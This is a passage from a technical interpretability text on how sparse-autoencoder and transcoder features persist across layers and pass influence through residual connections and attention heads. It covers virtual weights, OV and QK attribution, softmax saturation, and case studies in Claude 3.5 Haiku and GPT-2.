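A feature can disappear from the dictionary when it is merged with another, even though its vector remains in the stream. Suppose the stream is again $(2, 2, 1, 0)$ and one layer's dictionary has an entry for each coordinate. The next block adds nothing, but the next dictionary replaces the first two entries with one along $(1, 1, 0, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, because the first two properties usually occur together. That entry has an activation of 2.83, and the reconstruction error is zero. The source feature no longer has its own entry, but the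 target with read direction $(0.6, 0, 0, 0.8)$ still receives 1.2 from the first coordinate.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided matching by training one SAE on the residual vectors from every layer, so each entry has the same read and write directions throughout the model. On any given token, most entries were active at only one layer, although they had expected an entry to stay on for the rest of the model once it switched on. The layer could vary by token, so the same entry could be active at layer 3 on one token and at layer 9 on another.

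To measure this, they treated an entry's activations on one token as a distribution over layers, which has zero variance if the entry is active at only one layer. The average variance on a single token was about 1–10% of the variance for the same entry over all tokens. The main results come from Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the larger models, residual vectors at adjacent layers were more similar, and entries were active at more layers.

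A shared dictionary would fail to track a feature whose direction slowly rotated from layer to layer. Lawson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a "tuned lens", a learned map that converts each layer's vectors into the coordinates of the final layer. Entries then spread over slightly more layers on a single token, but the overall results were much the same.

The SAE's design may cause some of the switching off. It is a TopK SAE with 32 active entries per layer, so an entry can fall out of the top 32 while its vector is still in the stream. The single-layer result is therefore weaker evidence about the stream than it first appears, though it does show how little continuity a researcher will see in such a dictionary.

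### Why the counts disagree

Other work reports much more continuity. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) concluded in *Mechanistic Permutability* that certain features persist over several layers of Gemma 2. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites their work for a broader claim, that most residual-stream features stay "relatively unchanged" across layers.

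Balagansky and colleagues' method pairs every feature at one layer with exactly one feature at another. It chooses the pairing that minimizes the total squared distance between the paired features' SAE weights, after rescaling the weights by each feature's threshold to account for the residual stream's growth across layers. Every feature gets a partner, even if the other layer has nothing like it, so the number of pairs doesn't measure how many features persist. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't match one to one.

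A language model judged each pair by comparing the written descriptions of the two features. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the first layers of the 2-billion-parameter model, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. From layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually and remained noticeable for about five layers. The dictionaries may explain part of the poor early result. The number of active entries per token falls from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3, then rises to 125 at layer 4, and matching worked better with dictionaries whose sparsity was more even.

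A further experiment replaced a layer with the pairing by encoding the stream at one layer, relabelling the features as their partners, and decoding them with the next layer's dictionary. From layer 10 onwards, this did little damage to the model's predictions, but reusing the previous layer's reconstruction without relabelling worked at least as well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one layer changes the stream only a little, but it does little to show that the pairs are correct.

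The effect of the matching rule is clearest in GPT-2 small, because Cho and colleagues tracked features there with the same family of SAEs that Balcells and colleagues used. In the later layers, roughly 20% of features continue from one layer to the next under the correlation rule, while Cho and colleagues report 60–70%. They count a feature as persisting if some write direction in the next layer has a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with its own, a threshold three times the average for random pairs.

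A cosine of 0.3 is a lenient standard, because one direction then accounts for only 9% of the other's squared length, and with 24,576 candidates in the next layer, the best match will be far better than an average pair. The correlation threshold of 0.95 is strict, possibly too strict. Balcells and colleagues chose it by having a person look at pairs of features with their machine-written descriptions and decide whether the two features meant the same thing. The descriptions were often wrong. In one pair with a correlation of 0.99, the descriptions mentioned "padding or cushioning" and "objects with flat surfaces", but both features seem to respond to the word "pad". Mistakes like this make matching features look different, which would push the threshold up.

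Correlation and cosine similarity can also disagree when a block reads a feature and writes it back along a new direction. The feature then keeps its pattern of activation but loses its old direction. Something like this may happen at the start of GPT-2 small, where Cho and colleagues found that 87% of the features at layer 0 had no close direction at layer 1, compared with 16% from layer 1 to layer 2. They link the early change to attention, which starts to bring in context at this point. The "panic" feature had a correlation of 0.97 from layer 0 to layer 1. If its direction changed as most did, then the blocks of that layer rebuilt it, and its high correlation is not evidence that the residual stream carried it forward.

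Gemma-2-2B shows the same early break, with 83% of features having no close match at the first step and 52% at the second. In later layers fewer than 5% had no close match, so individual features seem to persist better than in GPT-2 small. The same study also measured how closely the spaces spanned by the 50 main directions of each layer's dictionary line up between layers, with 1 meaning identical. By this measure GPT-2 scored higher, with an average of 0.92 after the first five steps, compared with 0.51 for Gemma.

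Even for the same models, the number of similar feature pairs found depends on the pairing method. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) compared several methods on GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B by asking a language model whether the features in each matched pair were similar. The paper's own method produced substantially more pairs judged similar than the other methods did, for both adjacent and distant layers. This result is based on 100 pairs per setting.

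High similarity between write directions may be weak evidence that two features are related. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) matched the entries of a trained SAE to the random ones it had before training and got an average cosine similarity of 0.895. Successive versions of the SAE during training scored close to 1, even though features matched this way could be active on unrelated text. The problem is probably less severe between layers, because the two SAEs don't share a starting point, but it's a good reason to check activations as well as weights.

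The results are consistent with each other if the stream changes slowly after the early layers while the features that best describe it change faster. That would also explain why reusing the previous layer's vector works so well even though so many individual entries appear and disappear between layers. The largest model in these comparisons has 8 billion parameters, so it's unclear how much of this holds for the largest current models.

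### Virtual weights and interference

If vectors survive in the stream for several layers, it should be possible to find connections between features from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. Ameisen and colleagues tried this with cross-layer transcoders. Since each source $s$ writes a separate vector $u_s^{(\ell)}$ at every layer from its own onwards, its virtual weight to a target $t$ adds up all those it writes before the target's layer:

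$$V_{st} = \Big( \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} u_s^{(\ell)} \Big) \cdot v_t.$$

On a given prompt, the residual part of the edge from $s$ to $t$ is $a_s V_{st}$, apart from the normalisation scale.

Millions of features share one stream, so almost every pair has some connection. In Anthropic's 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of these weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Such connections are another example of interference and may never affect what the model does.

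Chance alone can produce many large overlaps between feature directions. Ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs. If their directions were random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, one pair in a million, or 50 million pairs, would have an overlap above 0.074, and the largest overlaps would be around 0.12. Trained directions will give different figures, but a connection in the top millionth can still be due to chance.

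To see how many connections the 18-layer model uses, Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features that had appeared in their attribution graphs for addition. They computed every virtual weight into and out of these features, then checked whether the two features in each pair were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Most of the smallest weights connected features that were never active together. More surprisingly, so did a significant proportion of the positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile. The source in such a pair may raise the target's pre-activation, but the two features were never active on the same token.

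Ameisen and colleagues call this suggestive rather than conclusive, since a larger sample of text might include the rare cases where the connection matters. The 1,000 features also came from one narrow task. The test doesn't work for negative weights, because when a source strongly suppresses a target, the suppression itself keeps the two from being active together.

One remedy is to combine the virtual weight with data on how the features behave:

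$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st}.$$

The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens, and the fraction is the source's average activation on tokens where the target is active, weighted by the target's activation. If the source always has activation 2 when the target is active, a virtual weight of 0.6 gives a score of 1.2. If the source and target are never active together, the score is zero. For the game-name feature, using this score removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a link to an "Ultimate frisbee" feature.

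But the fraction can easily dominate the result. Ameisen and colleagues found that some pairs with extremely small virtual weights scored high just because the features were so active together. Ranking pairs by this score therefore partly ranks them by co-activation, which is weak evidence of causation. The score is also zero for a source feature that always switches its target off.

Virtual weights were easier to interpret when Ameisen and colleagues restricted them to a single domain. Among features active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit addition prompts, most connections made sense. Features for the numbers being added connected to features for particular combinations of digits, which connected to features for the sum. Virtual weights look most trustworthy when we already know that both features take part in the same task.

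### Models that replace the plain sum

The predictions for the residual route all rest on the fact that each block's output enters the stream with a coefficient of exactly 1. Some newer designs give this up. Attention residuals, introduced in 2026, let each block choose how much to take from each earlier stage of the model:

$$x^{(\ell)} = \sum_{i < \ell} \alpha_{i \to \ell}\; y_i, \qquad \sum_{i < \ell} \alpha_{i \to \ell} = 1.$$

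Here $y_i$ is the vector from stage $i$, and the weights $\alpha_{i \to \ell}$ depend on the content of the vectors. This works like ordinary attention, but across depth instead of across tokens.

A source's contribution becomes $\alpha\, a\,(v \cdot u)$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the source's stage. In the running example, the target receives 0.6 if $\alpha$ is 0.5, and 0.3 if it is 0.25. The contribution stays at the same token, but it now depends on context, and it is no longer linear because changing the source can change the weights. Such a model would have less need to erase old vectors, since a block can give them small weights instead. Hyper-connections, another alternative, keep several parallel copies of the stream and mix them with learned matrices. A virtual weight would have to include every mixing matrix between the two features, and it would vary with context whenever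 the matrices do.

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested which earlier stages such a model depends on. The model had 600 million parameters and 28 layers, grouped into eight blocks to save memory, and learned its depth weights in training. Each of 200 prompts listed keys with their values, then gave one key and four possible values. Javadov set the weight on one kind of source to zero, scaled up the other weights to compensate, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell.

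| Source removed | Fall in log-probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54% |
| Token embedding | 7.25 | 23.5% |
| Current block | 4.18 | 32.5% |
| Older completed blocks | 1.80 | 47% |
| Most recent completed block | 0.08 | 54.5% |

Nearly all of the embedding's effect came through the MLPs in the first third of the layers. The older blocks mattered only to attention in the last third. So when this model's layers can read selectively, some late layers read vectors from much earlier and skip the block that has just finished. This evidence comes from only one trained model on an artificial task, where guessing alone would give 25%.

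The weights did not predict these effects well. The MLPs gave the embedding an average weight of 0.23 and the current block 0.60, but removing the embedding from their input had about five times the effect of removing the current block. The most recent completed block received nearly a tenth of the weight, but removing it had no measurable effect. It may still carry information that the model can get elsewhere, since this ablation only tests whether the model depends on a particular path.

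## Influence carried between tokens by attention

The vector that a source feature writes stays at its own token position unless an attention head moves it. The head's OV circuit transforms the vector, so it rarely arrives unchanged. How much of it arrives depends on the attention pattern, which can be treated as fixed for now.

### What one head moves

Let the source be active at position $s$ and the target sit at a later position $t$, and write $\alpha^h_{ts}$ for the weight that head $h$ at $t$ gives to $s$. The head adds

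$$\sum_r \alpha^h_{tr}\, M_h\, N(x_r)$$

to the residual stream at $t$, where the sum runs over $t$ and all earlier positions. The OV matrix $M_h$ is a product of two learned matrices. The value matrix compresses the $d$ numbers into a much shorter list, and the output matrix expands that list back to $d$ numbers. Both stay the same for every text.

The vector at $s$ includes the source's contribution $a\,u$. With normalisation held at 1, the head turns this into $\alpha^h_{ts}\, a\, M_h u$ at position $t$. A target there with read direction $v$ therefore receives, over all heads of the layer,

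$$a \sum_h \alpha^h_{ts}\,(v \cdot M_h u).$$

In the running example, the source has activation 2 and write direction $u = (1, 0, 0, 0)$, and the target has read direction $v = (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8)$. Suppose a head's OV circuit turns $u$ into $(0, 0, 0, 1)$, so $v \cdot M_h u$ is 0.8. At an attention weight of 0.5, the contribution is $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.8$. At a weight of 0.9, it is 1.44.

The same calculation works backwards from the target. The vector $M_h^{\top} v$ is the direction the target reads at the earlier position through this head, and it equals $(0.8, 0, 0, 0)$ here if the head ignores the other three coordinates. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, take the dot product of this vector with the whole residual vector at each earlier token and multiply by the attention weight. The result is each token's contribution, through each head, to a given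 transcoder feature. They keep only the unusually large contributions and mask the rest of the text, which makes it easier to see what activated the feature. They found that one feature at layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B responds to references to things the text has already mentioned.

### What the term predicts

When the attention pattern is fixed, the effect is linear, so doubling the source's activation doubles its contribution, and the contributions of different sources and heads add up. However, a change in the source can also change the pattern. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced circuits in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and they call their edge values exact only given the prompt's attention patterns and normalisation denominators.

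Context changes a feature's influence through the attention weight. In a single head, changing the weight can shrink the contribution to nothing but can't reverse its sign, since attention weights are never negative. The combined contribution of several heads can change sign. Suppose a second head has $v \cdot M_h u = -0.5$. If the first head gives the source a weight of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.1, the target receives $2 \times (0.4 - 0.05) = 0.7$. If another text changes these weights to 0.1 and 0.9, the target receives $-0.74$, although neither the source nor any matrix has changed.

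In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that an "in square brackets" feature in GPT-2 small's layer-1 attention output gets its input mainly from an "open bracket" feature one layer earlier. On average, a single head carries 83.8% of this contribution. That head attends to brackets whatever the current token is, but its attention weakens with distance, so nearby brackets have more effect. The same head also carries the influence of a "close bracket" feature, which suppresses the "in square brackets" feature. The open bracket's contribution can therefore exceed the "in square brackets" feature's total activation. In the string "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", it was 314% of that activation at the "3", presumably because the closing bracket just before the "3" suppressed the feature.

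Attention is the only part of a layer that can carry influence between tokens, because normalisation, the MLP and the two additions each work on one position at a time. The influence can only pass from earlier tokens to later ones, because heads in these models don't attend to later positions.

A head can also carry influence within one position, because a token can attend to itself. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so that weight is always 1. If a head's attention weight from the source's position to itself is 0.3, a target there receives $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ through the head and 1.2 through the residual stream. An edge between two features on the same token may therefore combine influence from both routes.

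Each head also carries only part of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a head projects the stream from 768 dimensions down to 64, so it doesn't carry any part of $u$ outside the 64 dimensions it reads. The part it does carry affects each target feature in proportion to $v \cdot M_h u$, where $v$ is the direction that the target reads.

### Copying and transforming

The simplest thing an attention head can do is copy. In the sentence "Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM", where "WebM" has already occurred once, GPT-2 small has a feature on the second "Web" that promotes "M" as the next token. Ge and colleagues traced 35% of this feature's activation to a single "M" feature on the first "M", and another 33% to seven related features there. Most of this came through one head.

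Even here the feature changes its role. The source feature indicates that the current token is "M", while the target feature raises the probability that the next token will be "M". *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes the same change in a head of Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches rhymes. From the end of "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream". Its OV circuit then turns a feature for "the current token is a line break" into one for "say a line break", as an ordinary copying head would.

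The acronym prompt from the section on influence, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", also requires the model to extract a letter from each word. Ameisen and colleagues found edges from features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying each word's first letter in the right place in the acronym. Those features feed into another that promotes "DAG". They say the attention heads write into a part of the residual stream that the MLPs at the final token then amplify. The word features also have direct edges to the output that pass through heads but no MLPs, so the OV circuits do some of the conversion from word to letter on their own.

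An OV circuit can replace a meaning with its opposite. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with *grand*. Anthropic's earlier attribution graph for this prompt had edges from "small" features to "large" features but did not explain them. Kamath and colleagues traced these edges to a limited set of attention heads. "Opposite" features at the final token and "adjective" features at *petit* help make these heads attend to *petit*.

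When Kamath and colleagues turned down the "opposite" features on the query side, the model became much less likely to output *grand* and began to output *petit* or near-synonyms such as *peu* and *faible*. Turning down the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect. This fits the idea that the heads' weights contain a fixed conversion from "small" to "large", and that the context determines how much the model uses it. A researcher who tested the "small" feature only on texts without "opposite" could easily miss its influence on "large".

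Similar conversions exist in much smaller models. *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, a LessWrong post, tested 54 pairs of opposites in 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters. It multiplied each word's vector by a head's OV matrix and then by the model's output matrix, and checked which of the 108 words scored highest. For the best head in Pythia-1b, the correct opposite scored highest a little over 60% of the time, and 11 of the 13 models seemed to have an antonym head.

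In these heads, the largest eigenvalues of the OV matrix tend to be negative and close to −1. An eigenvalue of −1 means the matrix turns some direction $e$ into $-e$, which is a plausible way to turn "hot" into "cold" while keeping the fact that both are temperatures. But attempts to manipulate those directions were inconclusive. Ablations on a list of opposites also gave mixed support, since the head with the best score in the weights was the most important one in only two of the four models tested.

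A label like "antonym head" may describe only part of what a head does. Luger and colleagues found that a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which earlier research had linked to measuring the width of a line of text, also joins the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. An MLP neuron would write the same direction for all three functions, but a head can write in many directions, so later blocks may be able to respond differently to each function.

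### One head reading what another wrote

What a head delivers becomes part of the residual stream at its new position, and a head in a later layer can pick it up and move it again. Suppose the first head moves the source from position $s$ to $q$, and a second head moves the result from $q$ to $t$. The contribution to the target is

$$a\;\alpha^{(2)}_{tq}\,\alpha^{(1)}_{qs}\;(v \cdot M_2 M_1 u).$$

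In the example, the first head has an attention weight of 0.5, so it writes $2 \times 0.5 \times (0, 0, 0, 1) = (0, 0, 0, 1)$. If the second head also has a weight of 0.5 and turns $(0, 0, 0, 1)$ into $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, the target receives $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. Together, the two heads act like a single head with OV matrix $M_2 M_1$ and an attention weight equal to the product of their weights.

Elhage and colleagues called this value composition. They distinguished it from key and query composition, in which the later head uses what the earlier one wrote to decide where to attend. HeadVis gives an example of key composition in a text about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head attends from "a" in "we've had a real laugh" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and writes Zambia features at "a". Because of those features, a later head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a". After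 heads have moved features between positions, the word at a position can be a poor guide to the features in the residual stream there.

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) examines how many of the residual stream's dimensions one attention head needs to pass information to another. It studies GPT-2 small on a task that researchers already understood fairly well, in which the model should complete "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One head detects that a name has occurred twice. "Inhibition" heads in later layers read this signal through their values, and their output makes another head, which copies names, attend less to the first "John".

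A natural measure of the connection between two heads is the size of the product of their matrices divided by the sizes of the two matrices. On whole heads it didn't work, since heads known to interact scored no higher than random ones. Merullo and colleagues therefore used the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as

$$M = \sum_i s_i\, p_i\, q_i^{\top}.$$

Each piece of an attention head reads one direction $q_i$, writes one direction $p_i$, and has a strength $s_i$. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 pieces. In the head that detects repeated names, two pieces connected to the inhibition heads far more strongly than the other 62 did. In one inhibition head, a single piece's connection to the head that copies names was five standard deviations above the average.

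Removing the best-connected piece from a single inhibition head reduced the copying head's preference for "Mary" by 7–14% for three of the four inhibition heads. Replacing an inhibition head's output with a multiple of one such direction could also switch attention between the first and second name, whatever the names were. So the direction carries a name's position in the list rather than the name itself. Merullo and colleagues found channels of one or two dimensions for value and query composition, but none for key composition.

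A narrow channel may also limit what the model can do. On a task with longer lists, the directions of three inhibition heads formed a three-dimensional space with a separate region for each item. The regions began to break up when the lists reached about nine or ten items. Moving the heads' outputs to the right region raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%.

These results come from a small 2019 model, and Merullo and colleagues knew in advance which heads to examine. More recent work supports the general idea. *Beyond Components* (2025) found that most heads act strongly along only a few singular directions, and that scaling such directions could change which gendered pronoun a model chose. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes each head as a set of gated channels. Information passes when the two tokens match a pair of singular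 directions in the QK matrix and the attended token also matches one in the OV matrix.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, returned to the score for whole heads and got better results from it. If two heads have random orientations in a $d$-dimensional stream, there are exact formulas for the expected square of the score, which is $1/d$, and for its variance. Wang compared the score of every pair of heads in seven models with the distribution expected by chance for that pair. Between 70% and 89% of pairs were far from chance, some strongly aligned and others less aligned than random heads would be. The strongest connections included the known induction circuits, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a token, although Wang hadn't searched for them specifically. The better baseline is probably one reason the score worked for Wang and not for Merullo and colleagues.

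Deleting two dimensions of the stream, chosen using these scores, removed 82–96% of this copying ability in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. This is strong evidence that a narrow channel can be essential to a behaviour. The map has the same weakness as virtual weights, because it includes every connection the weights allow, even those the model never uses.

Some heads probably need wide channels, meaning channels with many dimensions. A signal such as "the second name" fits in one dimension, but a head that copies whichever token it attends to must distinguish thousands of tokens. Luger and colleagues suspect that sums of one-dimensional heads can't approximate every real head well. Their best candidate for a wide channel is a mid-layer head that repeats whatever content the model has marked as relevant, such as the answers to multiple-choice questions or the speakers in a dialogue,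 though they are still far from fully describing it.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

Ge and colleagues could easily identify their bracket head because only one attention block lies between the two features. Seven attention blocks lie between a transcoder feature at layer 5 and one at layer 12. At each block, the source feature's vector can pass through any one of the heads or bypass them through the residual stream. With 12 heads per layer, there are $13^7$, or about 63 million, possible paths. With 32 heads per layer, there are about 43 billion. Each path through several heads can also go through different intermediate tokens, which increases the number further.

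Calculating the total still takes little compute, because multiplying the layers' matrices together adds up all the paths without listing them. An attribution graph can therefore contain a reliable edge from "small" to "large" without showing which heads produced it. Cross-layer transcoders don't identify the heads either, since they replace the MLPs and leave the chains of heads unchanged. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a search algorithm might find the important paths, but they haven't tried it.

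They instead chose to place feature checkpoints at every layer. If the graph describes the whole residual stream in terms of features after each layer, every edge crosses just one attention block. The attention part of each edge is then the sum over heads from the section on influence, and each term is one head's loading on the edge. A loading is the value-carrying term with the target's write direction in place of its read direction, multiplied by the target's activation. For each edge, a researcher can rank the heads by loading and then ask why the top few attended where they did. Researchers found the antonym heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku from such a ranking.

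The model may still succeed without a head that has a high loading. In a prompt where Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats the name "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads to control the copying. They think this is because heads in later layers start attending to the name when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many.

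The checkpoints also make the rest of the graph worse, because SAEs on the residual stream put the MLPs' nonlinearity back between features. Kamath and colleagues tried two other methods that keep the transcoders. One adds SAEs for the output of each attention block, and the other replaces the block with a "multi-token transcoder", whose features move between tokens along combinations of heads. Both methods built up so much error across layers that error nodes dominated the graphs. They also give each feature a single output direction, which, as Luger and colleagues point out, splits a behaviour like copying into many separate features.

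Even with residual-stream SAEs, errors can hide the influence a researcher is looking for. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, Kamath and colleagues found "correct answer" features on the token "1945". They tried to trace how the question had activated those features, but error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

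## Influence on where attention looks

In the multiple-choice question about World War II, the "correct answer" features on "1945" raise the attention that certain heads give to that token, and those heads then copy the label "B" from it to the final token. A feature can influence a target this way even if none of its own vector reaches the target. Calculations that treat the attention pattern as fixed leave out this influence.

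### The score as a sum over pairs

A head first computes a score for each position it could attend to, then converts the scores into weights. Let $t$ be the query position, where the head writes its output, and $s$ a key position, which may be $t$ itself or any earlier position. Leaving normalisation aside, the score is

$$e_{ts} = \frac{x_t^{\top} W x_s}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $W$ is the product of the head's query and key matrices and $d_h$ is the number of dimensions the head works in. This expression is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each of the two vectors while the other stays fixed. If an SAE rewrites both vectors as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

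$$e_{ts} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, a_j\, g_{ij} + \text{other terms}, \qquad g_{ij} = \frac{u_i^{\top} W u_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

Here $i$ runs over the features active at the query position and $j$ over those at the key position. The pair weight $g_{ij}$ depends only on the trained weights. The other terms contain the SAE's constant vectors and its reconstruction errors. Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown QK attribution and read it by listing the terms in order of size.

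Suppose a key-side feature has activation 2, a query-side feature has activation 1, and their pair weight is 1. The pair adds 2 to the score, which rises to 4 if either activation doubles and to 8 if both do. If the query-side feature is absent, the pair adds nothing. The constant vectors allow some exceptions, because a key-side feature paired with the query side's constant can raise the score regardless of what else is active at the query position.

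### From scores to weights

The softmax turns scores into weights that sum to one:

$$\alpha_{ts} = \frac{e^{\,e_{ts}}}{\sum_r e^{\,e_{tr}}}.$$

If a head can attend to only two positions and their scores are equal, each gets a weight of 0.5. A feature that adds 2 to one score raises that position's weight to 0.88. Adding 4 instead of 2 raises it only to 0.98.

The effect on a target also depends on what the positions contain. Let $c_r$ be the amount that position $r$ would contribute to the target's pre-activation if it had all of the head's attention. The head then contributes $\sum_r \alpha_{tr} c_r$, and a small rise in the score of position $s$ changes this at the rate

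$$\alpha_{ts}\Big(c_s - \sum_r \alpha_{tr} c_r\Big).$$

The bracket is the difference between the content at $s$ and the average content the head already reads. If every position holds the same content, this difference is zero, and moving attention between positions doesn't change the head's output.

In the previous section's copying example, the source had activation 2 and the head's OV circuit gave it a connection of 0.8 to the target, so $c_s$ is 1.6. At a weight of 0.5, the target received 0.8. If a second feature at the same position adds 2 to the score, and there is nothing relevant at the rival position, the weight rises to 0.88 and the target receives $0.88 \times 1.6 = 1.41$. The second feature has added 0.61, even if its own direction is orthogonal to everything the target reads. At twice the activation, it would add 0.77.

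This route should therefore do badly on the linearity test. Its influence also depends on context, because the source has much effect only when there is a partner feature at the other position and the competing positions have close enough scores. If a rival position's score is 6 higher, adding 2 to the lower score raises its attention weight only from 0.002 to 0.018. The influence is also nonlocal, since a key-side feature can change what the head writes at any later position with a suitable query, and a query-side feature changes what its own position receives from elsewhere. The targets that respond are those that read the moved content, so the source's write direction is a poor guide to which targets they are.

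### Gradients at a saturated softmax

The slope of a position's weight with respect to its score is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 but only 0.018 when it is 0.98. Suppose one feature supplies the whole lead of 4 in score that gives its position a weight of 0.98. Removing that feature lowers the weight by 0.48, to 0.5. Attribution patching multiplies the slope by the change in score and predicts a fall of only 0.07. With a lead of 8, the true fall is 0.50 and the predicted fall is 0.003, nearly 200 times too small. Ranking features by gradient could therefore miss the one that determines where the head attends, and the error is greatest when the head attends almost entirely to one position.

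The slope is just as flat when the weight is close to zero, so gradients also miss features that would draw the head's attention if they were stronger. Gradients overestimate a feature's effect in the middle of the range. If two positions have equal scores, the slope implies that adding 4 to one score will raise its weight from 0.5 to 1.5, but a weight cannot exceed 1.

Second-order corrections like those Zhang and Wang tested help only partly here. For the lead of 4, they raise the predicted fall from 0.07 to 0.21. Integrated gradients with ten points gets within about 10% of the true value. The simplest remedy is to calculate the new scores and apply the softmax again, which takes very little compute for a single head.

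Saturation can also make ablation misleading. If two features each add 4 to the same score, the position's weight is 0.9997. Removing either one lowers the weight only to 0.98, though removing both lowers it to 0.5. QK attributions avoid these problems by stopping at the score, where each feature's 4 appears in full, but they don't show how much of the weight depends on each feature.

### Cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku

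Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph had a strong edge from "Sally" features to the output, which showed that the model copied the name but not why any head attended to it. Kamath and colleagues examined the feature pairs that contributed to the attention scores of heads with high loadings on that edge. The heads seemed to combine two heuristics, one favouring any name and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles.

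To test the second rule, they scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the first "Sally", but only in the input to those heads' QK circuits, so the content that the heads copied stayed the same. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This is strong evidence that a feature can act through attention weights alone. As described in the previous section, they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect, apparently because later heads compensated.

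The first "Sally" also has to carry the information that "Aunt" came before it. Earlier heads attend from "Sally" to "Aunt", mainly because "first name" features on the query side interact with "title preceding name" features on the key side. These heads write a "last token was Aunt" feature at "Sally". The first "Aunt" therefore influences the output through two attention patterns in succession.

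One attention score can include several independent interactions. When a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", a query-side "Mary" feature interacts with a key-side "token after 'Mary'" feature, and "name of aunt or uncle" features at the two positions interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", are weak, so these heads don't rely on one general similarity between the tokens. A researcher who tested only one of the two interactions would underestimate how much the score depends on features.

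The same method explains the multiple-choice answer. On the key side is the "correct answer" feature. Luger and colleagues identify the query-side feature it interacts with as one for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. "Correct answer" also interacts with the query side's constant vector, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the context calls for a choice. Kamath and colleagues turned the "correct answer" feature down on the tokens of answer B, and in further runs also turned it up on A or C. They report that these experiments validated the mechanism.

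One of these heads is the head from the previous section that repeats whatever the model has marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the texts where it was most active, and its scores involved different features in other settings. Many of these features are nearly orthogonal to "correct answer" in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them and "correct answer" to similar directions. Features that are nearly orthogonal in the stream can therefore have almost the same effect on where a head attends.

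In the third case, the model answers "Yes" to "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the stated colour, as they had expected. Instead, two sets of heads can attend from the colour word back to "banana". In the "concordance" heads, "yellow" on the query side and "banana" on the key side raise the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lower it. In the "discordance" heads, the signs are reversed.

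The concordance heads convert features at "banana" into a "plausible properties of things" feature, and the discordance heads convert them into a "discordant statements" feature. So broadly similar content at "banana" can lead to either answer, depending on which heads attend to it. On the "yellow" prompt, Kamath and colleagues turned one "yellow" feature down and one "red" feature up in the query-side input to these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No".

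Changing the answer from "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger interventions than changing it from "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so a "Yes" would require more checks to succeed. The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", using a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5. This makes it unlikely that the circuit is specific to bananas, but the researchers still describe their account as preliminary.

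Luger and colleagues provide a larger test of negative pair weights. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, but one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, a particular head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the other four. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices are applied, the average is −0.47 for the country's own cities and about zero for cities elsewhere. Similarity in the residual stream would therefore have given the wrong sign for the effect of a country and its own cities on this head.

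### Competition between positions

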